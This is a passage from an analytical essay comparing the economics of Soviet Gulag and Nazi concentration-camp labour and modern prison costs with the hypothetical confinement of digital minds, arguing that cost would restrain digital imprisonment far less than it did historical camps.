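Some camps were productive at first. In Kolyma, a gold-mining region in the Far East, prisoners worked the richest deposits in the 1930s, and each cubic metre of sand yielded 19 to 27 grams of gold. By 1946 and 1947 the yield had fallen to 7 grams, according to Khlevnyuk in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*. Other projects were of little use even when new. About 140,000 prisoners worked on the White Sea–Baltic Canal, which carried 44% of its capacity in 1940 and 20% in 1950. The state spent 3.3 billion roubles on an Arctic railway that it never finished, and many people died building it.

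Khlevnyuk thinks the supply of prisoners helped cause this waste. The government had so many workers that it could start a huge project without first working out whether anyone needed it. Labour that seemed cheap therefore led to more spending and more forced labour.

### From smaller rations to wages

Norilsk, an Arctic mining and metals complex, was one of the Gulag's most important sites. *Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes how managers there could punish prisoners almost as they liked but relied more on rewards over time.

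A prisoner who missed the work target got less food. Managers had to use this punishment cautiously, because a hungry prisoner soon became too weak to meet any target, and dysentery and tuberculosis often followed. They also used food as a reward. In the late 1930s they took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and gave it back only as a bonus. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer named Gayevsky proposed an improvement that saved 185,100 roubles. He received 100 roubles and the right to eat engineers' meals, and seems to have valued the meals more.

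Shorter sentences were among the most effective rewards, but Lavrenty Beria, who ran the interior ministry, abolished them in 1939 because the camps were losing good workers after a third or half of their terms. Norilsk brought them back in 1950, and a miner who beat the target by more than 20% could take three days off his sentence for each day worked.

Most camps began paying wages in the same year. At Norilsk in 1952, the average prisoner received about 225 roubles a month in cash, after deductions for food and clothing. That was about 15% of what free workers earned in comparable jobs, but inspectors reported that wages had given most inmates a major incentive to produce more.

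The ministry also replaced some prisoners with employees. Norilsk had one free worker for every four or five prisoners in 1941 and one for every two in 1949. However, most of these "free" workers were former prisoners or exiles, and many could not leave. Where guards were scarce, camps let prisoners walk to work without an escort. Even after these changes, more than a quarter of the Gulag's prisoners on piecework missed their targets in 1951 and 1952.

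### The releases of 1953

By 1951, senior officials wanted a much smaller system. That year a deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile, where they would work for wages and support themselves. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* reports that this would have saved the state 8 billion roubles a year in upkeep. That is 3,200 roubles for each of 2.5 million prisoners, or about two months' pay for a skilled miner. The head of the Gulag objected that the change would disrupt production and require heavy investment, and the ministry rejected the proposal.

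Stalin died on 5 March 1953. The amnesty decree came out three weeks later, and within about three months the state had released some 1.5 million people, 60% of all prisoners. Their mix of offences almost exactly matched Mamulov's list. For example, people convicted of stealing public property made up 35% of his list and 33% of those released. The government also cancelled construction projects estimated to cost a total of 49 billion roubles, nearly half of the ministry's programme.

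Tikhonov concludes that the amnesty served the ministry's interests, since it had long held in internal papers that the Gulag "cost more than it produced". Khlevnyuk adds that rebellions and gang violence had made the camps harder to run.

But not every release made economic sense. Stalin's largest amnesty, in 1945, went ahead despite objections from the ministry's leaders and at great cost to the camps (Alexopoulos, 2017, *Amnesty 1945*).

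### Prisoners for hire in Nazi Germany

The SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, hired prisoners out to companies. From October 1942, firms in Germany paid six marks a day for a skilled man and four for an unskilled one. In occupied eastern Europe, including Auschwitz, the rates were four and three marks. Firms also paid to build and maintain the compound, according to a passage from the historian Nikolaus Wachsmann on the book site Babelio. The SS's own businesses generally paid 0.30 marks.

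Starving people can't work as fast as healthy ones, so these rates were not as low as they sound. If a free labourer cost a firm an assumed eight marks a day, an unskilled prisoner at four marks saved money only by doing more than half as much work, even before counting the cost of the compound. Spoerer compares the fees with productivity in *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?* and finds that camp labour was not generally cheap. Firms used it largely because other workers had become hard to find.

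Disease among the prisoners also cost their exploiters money. After typhoid broke out at Dachau in January 1943 and cut off the supply of prisoners, the company Allach-Munich asked the SS economic office to compensate it for its losses, according to Nuremberg trial records from the Mazal Library.

As labour ran short during the war, the SS ordered camp doctors in December 1942 to reduce deaths among prisoners who could work. By August 1943 the monthly death rate it reported had fallen from 10% to about 2%. By 1944 most prisoners were in subcamps near the arms factories that needed them (Buggeln 2009, *Building to death*). Their usefulness did not reliably protect them. Conditions differed enormously between subcamps, and some were even worse than the main camps.

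Michael Thad Allen's *The Business of Genocide* (2002) shows that the SS ran its own companies poorly. At Oranienburg, for instance, it built a large brickworks with machinery that did not suit the local clay. Allen argues that many of the managers were committed to Nazi ideology, not just to making money.

A widely quoted calculation gives the opposite impression, that the SS had worked out precisely how to profit from killing. It subtracts 0.70 marks a day for food and clothing from six marks in rent, then multiplies the remaining 5.30 by 270 days, the average time a prisoner was expected to live, to get 1,431 marks. The victim's gold teeth, clothes and valuables bring the total to about 1,630.

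The origin of this calculation is uncertain. A German teaching sheet, *Welchen Gewinn brachte ein Häftling?*, credits it to Oswald Pohl, head of the SS economic office, but cites only a later edition of *Der SS-Staat* (Kogon, 1946), a book by a Buchenwald survivor. A French page, *Calcul de la rentabilité d'un massacre* (2020), calls it a document from Dachau but takes it from a 2010 book about a different camp. Neither source leads to an original SS document.

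The sum is also a poor guide to profit, whoever wrote it. It assumes that every prisoner was hired out at the skilled rate for 270 days in a row, with none lost to illness. It leaves out the costs of guards, housing and administration. At the unskilled rate, the 1,431 marks would fall to 891 before subtracting any of these costs.

### What a prisoner costs today

Modern prisons cost far more per head, and governments run them without expecting a profit. The US Bureau of Prisons spent an average of $47,162 per federal inmate in fiscal year 2024, excluding those in halfway houses, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Releases Official Price Tag for Federal Prison Stay* (2025). In England and Wales, public-sector prisons spent £60,018 per prisoner in 2024–25, or about $80,000. *Cost of a prison place rises above £60,000 per year* (2026) gives averages of £83,987 for women and £55,560 for men.

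Much of this is spent on staff. England and Wales had 22,716 prison officers in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Additional data* (2026). Public-sector prisons held about 66,000 people, or one officer for every three prisoners. If an officer costs £55,000 a year, including pension contributions, officers alone account for about £19,000 per prisoner, nearly a third of the total. Including managers, teachers and other staff would raise the share.

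This money pays for prisons that very few people escape from. England and Wales recorded 14 escapes from prisons and escorts in 2025–26, and 78 cases of absconding, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Prisons data*.

The cheapest digital mind considered earlier, at $17,500 a year, would cost about a third as much as an American federal prisoner. A detailed emulation, at an estimated $350 million, would cost 7,400 times as much as the prisoner. If computing power per dollar kept rising sevenfold every four years, the emulation would cost no more than the prisoner after about 18 years.

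### Why employers use force

In a 1984 paper on slavery and supervision, Stefano Fenoaltea distinguished work that needs effort from work that needs care. The threat of pain makes people work hard, but it also makes them anxious and resentful, so they break tools and spoil delicate work. Threats therefore work better in jobs like digging, where an overseer can see who is slacking, than in skilled jobs, where rewards are more effective. The Soviet camp at Norilsk broadly fits this pattern, since skilled workers there got the larger bonuses while prisoners did most of the heavy construction.

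A digital overseer could watch every keystroke at little cost and restore a resentful worker from a backup made before the resentment began. Threats might then work in more jobs than they do with people. But monitoring won't help an owner who can't tell good research from mediocre research.

Evsey Domar asked in 1970 why serfdom and slavery appeared where they did. Where land is free, a landowner can't live off hired workers, because they would leave to farm for themselves. Landowners then want the state to tie workers to the land. Scarce labour creates a motive for coercion, but Domar stressed that a government must also be willing to help. For example, serfdom did not return to western Europe after the Black Death, even though labour was scarce.

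Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained in 2011 how a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, so an employer gains more by forcing them to work. But scarcity also improves the jobs they could escape to, which makes them harder to hold and coercion less worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on how good those other jobs are and how easily workers can reach them.

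Hanson expects copying to make digital labour plentiful and cheap, which would remove Domar's motive for coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's second effect offers less protection, because a mind locked inside one owner's machines can't reach another employer, however much that employer would pay. A shortage of digital workers would therefore only make each one more valuable to its owner.

### Which costs disappear

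The table compares the main costs of a camp or prison with their digital counterparts.

| Cost | Camps and prisons | Digital confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Police, courts and transport for every prisoner | Building, buying or stealing one mind, which the owner can then copy |
| Food | Daily rations, with weaker workers if the keeper cuts them | Electricity, with slower minds if the owner cuts it |
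| Housing | Barracks or cells, heating and clothing | Chips, memory, buildings and cooling, the largest cost at present |
| Guards | One for every three to ten prisoners | A few administrators, however many minds there are |
| Escape | The keeper loses one prisoner | A copy gets out while the original stays confined |
| Death and replacement | The keeper loses a worker and any training | The owner restores a backup |
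| Poor work | Slacking, false reports and sabotage | The same, but the owner can copy the best worker and delete the rest |
| Exposure | Thousands of witnesses and visible sites | Few witnesses, but also logs, staff and power bills |

The saving on guards could be very large. Suppose 12 administrators, each costing $200,000 a year, look after a facility around the clock. Security would cost $2,400 a year per mind if the facility held a thousand minds, and $2.40 if the same staff looked after a million. English prisons spend about £19,000 on officers for each prisoner.

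The Gulag had to feed inmates who were too ill to work, whereas the owner of a digital workforce could pause or delete any mind that earned less than it cost to run. This saving is only available to an owner who wants labour, because someone who confines minds to punish them has to pay to run all of them all the time.

Capture is a one-off cost, but it could be high. Scanning a brain might cost billions of dollars, as estimated earlier, so for some time a would-be jailer might find it easier to steal a digital mind than to make one. Digital minds and their owners would then have to spend money protecting every copy.

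The copies would also be hard to confine. A mind of 50 terabytes could leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 hours, and one of 8,000 terabytes in about 74 days. An escaped copy would not relieve the victim who remains inside, but it could be disastrous for the owner, because it would be a witness with a perfect memory of what happened. A facility with no outside connection would prevent such escapes but make the minds less useful as workers.

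Secrecy made the Gulag harder to run. Harrison, an economic historian, describes how the camps' locations became so closely guarded in 1949 that officials struggled to do ordinary business with suppliers, because they could not say where the camps were. A digital camp could be hidden more easily. A thousand of the most energy-efficient minds would draw about a megawatt, which nobody would notice in a data centre that used a hundred. A million would draw a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outsiders would see that the site existed, but they could not tell from the power bill what it was computing.

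Hardware, energy, security and the risk of exposure would still restrain a digital jailer. Hardware and energy needs grow with the number of minds, but they are also the constraints that technical progress reduces. Security needs and the risk of exposure depend mainly on how many people and organisations have access to the machines, so both could stay low even with an enormous number of victims.

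### Did cost restrain the camps?

History supports the claim that cost can shape forced labour and help to end it. The Gulag began paying wages because prisoners driven by hunger and punishment produced too little, and the SS tried to keep more workers alive when it could not easily replace them. In 1953, soon after Stalin died, the Soviet state freed most of its prisoners under a plan that officials had drawn up to save money. Stalin had been the only obstacle to their release.

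The timing weakens the lesson, because the losses did not close the camps while Stalin was alive. Officials had known for years that the camps lost money, and proposals for large-scale exile had circulated since at least 1949. The losses and proposals gave his successors a reason to act and a plan to follow. That effect depended on a change of ruler, and a digital ruler who did not age might never have a successor.

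Economic limits on imprisonment also contributed to mass killing. Between August 1937 and November 1938, the Soviet state executed almost 700,000 people. Khlevnyuk says one important reason was that the camps could not make use of so many extra prisoners. An operator who ran short of compute might similarly delete minds instead of releasing them. That would end their suffering, but few people would consider it humane.

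A digital camp would avoid most of the Gulag's main costs. The Gulag lost money on guards, on inmates who couldn't work, and on poor work by those who could. A digital camp would need hardly any guards and would not have to support anyone who was ill. Even if cost was as important as any other reason for the Gulag's end, it would put much less pressure on a digital camp once hardware was cheap.

At least as much evidence supports a second lesson, that states will run camps at a loss when they have political reasons to. Many of those executed in 1937 and 1938 were healthy men and skilled workers whom the ministry's own projects badly needed. Khlevnyuk found no proposal by the secret police to arrest more people to fill a labour shortage, and Gregory notes that the Gulag's planners consistently expected the number of prisoners to fall. Political campaigns filled the camps, and officials then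 looked for work for the prisoners.

In the spring and summer of 1944, when German industry was desperate for workers, the SS deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz and murdered most of them on arrival. It selected some for forced labour, but no calculation about labour can explain why it killed the rest, or why the state used trains and staff for the killing in the middle of a war.

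Ordinary states also pay for confinement that brings in no revenue, even though they are more careful with money than these regimes, which were arguably exceptional and lasted only 12 years in one case and a few decades in the other. The prison and probation service of England and Wales spent a net £7.2 billion in 2024–25, according to its annual accounts, and HMPPS (2025) gives a figure of £6.7 billion for the previous year. The 2024–25 figure is just over half a percent of British public spending, which was roughly £1.3 trillion.

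Even half a percent of a civilisation's budget could support digital confinement on a large scale. With that share of the 1,700 terawatts considered earlier, a civilisation using today's chips could confine over 9 billion minds. If those minds suffered throughout, then after about 530 years their combined years of suffering would equal the total years that all humans have lived.

This comparison is unfair to modern prisons because governments lock people up largely to protect the public, and much of the suffering is a by-product. A digital offender could not hurt anybody while paused, so a state that wanted safety could store the mind, which would be much cheaper than running it in a cell. Storing a paused mind of 50 terabytes would cost only about $500 a year at the price assumed earlier. Only a state that wanted the offender to experience the punishment would pay for the computation. We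 can't tell from prison budgets how many voters want that, or how much they would spend on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet figures are less reliable than they look. Prisoners and their bosses commonly inflated reports of the work they had done, a practice known as *tufta*. The state also set the prices of what the camps bought and produced, so a reported loss might partly reflect those prices. Fear of the camps may also have made free workers accept lower wages, a gain to the state that would not have appeared in the camps' accounts. Few historians think the Gulag was efficient, but nobody knows exactly how much it lost.

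Prisoners were also valuable because the Soviet Union lacked good alternatives, a reason that may not apply to digital minds. In 1940, digging a canal in the Arctic without prisoners would have meant paying free workers a great deal or buying machines that the country did not have. As machines arrived, the need for prisoners fell. Between 1946 and 1952, the mechanised share of earth-moving on the ministry's projects rose from 52% to 88%, and the work increasingly needed skilled people who cared about the equipment. A digital forced labourer would compete from the start with software that feels nothing, so the economic motive could fade much faster than it did in the camps, although the political motive would not.

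Population also limited the number of prisoners in the past. The Soviet Union could not imprison more people than it had, and every worker it arrested was one fewer in the fields and factories. A state that imprisons copies of a digital mind takes no one away from other work and gives up only the compute used to run them, so it could have more prisoners than citizens.

Finally, camps needed many people to cooperate. In 1953, they relied on 257,000 guards, as well as clerks, drivers and doctors, any of whom might refuse to work, take bribes, help a prisoner or talk about the camp later. Shortages of guards gave prisoners some freedom of movement, and rebellions made the camps expensive to control. A dozen administrators could run a digital camp of a million minds, and an automated system might need none. Historical spending on wages and rations may therefore understate how much restraint digital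 confinement would remove, because it does not include the difficulty of finding enough people willing to do the work.
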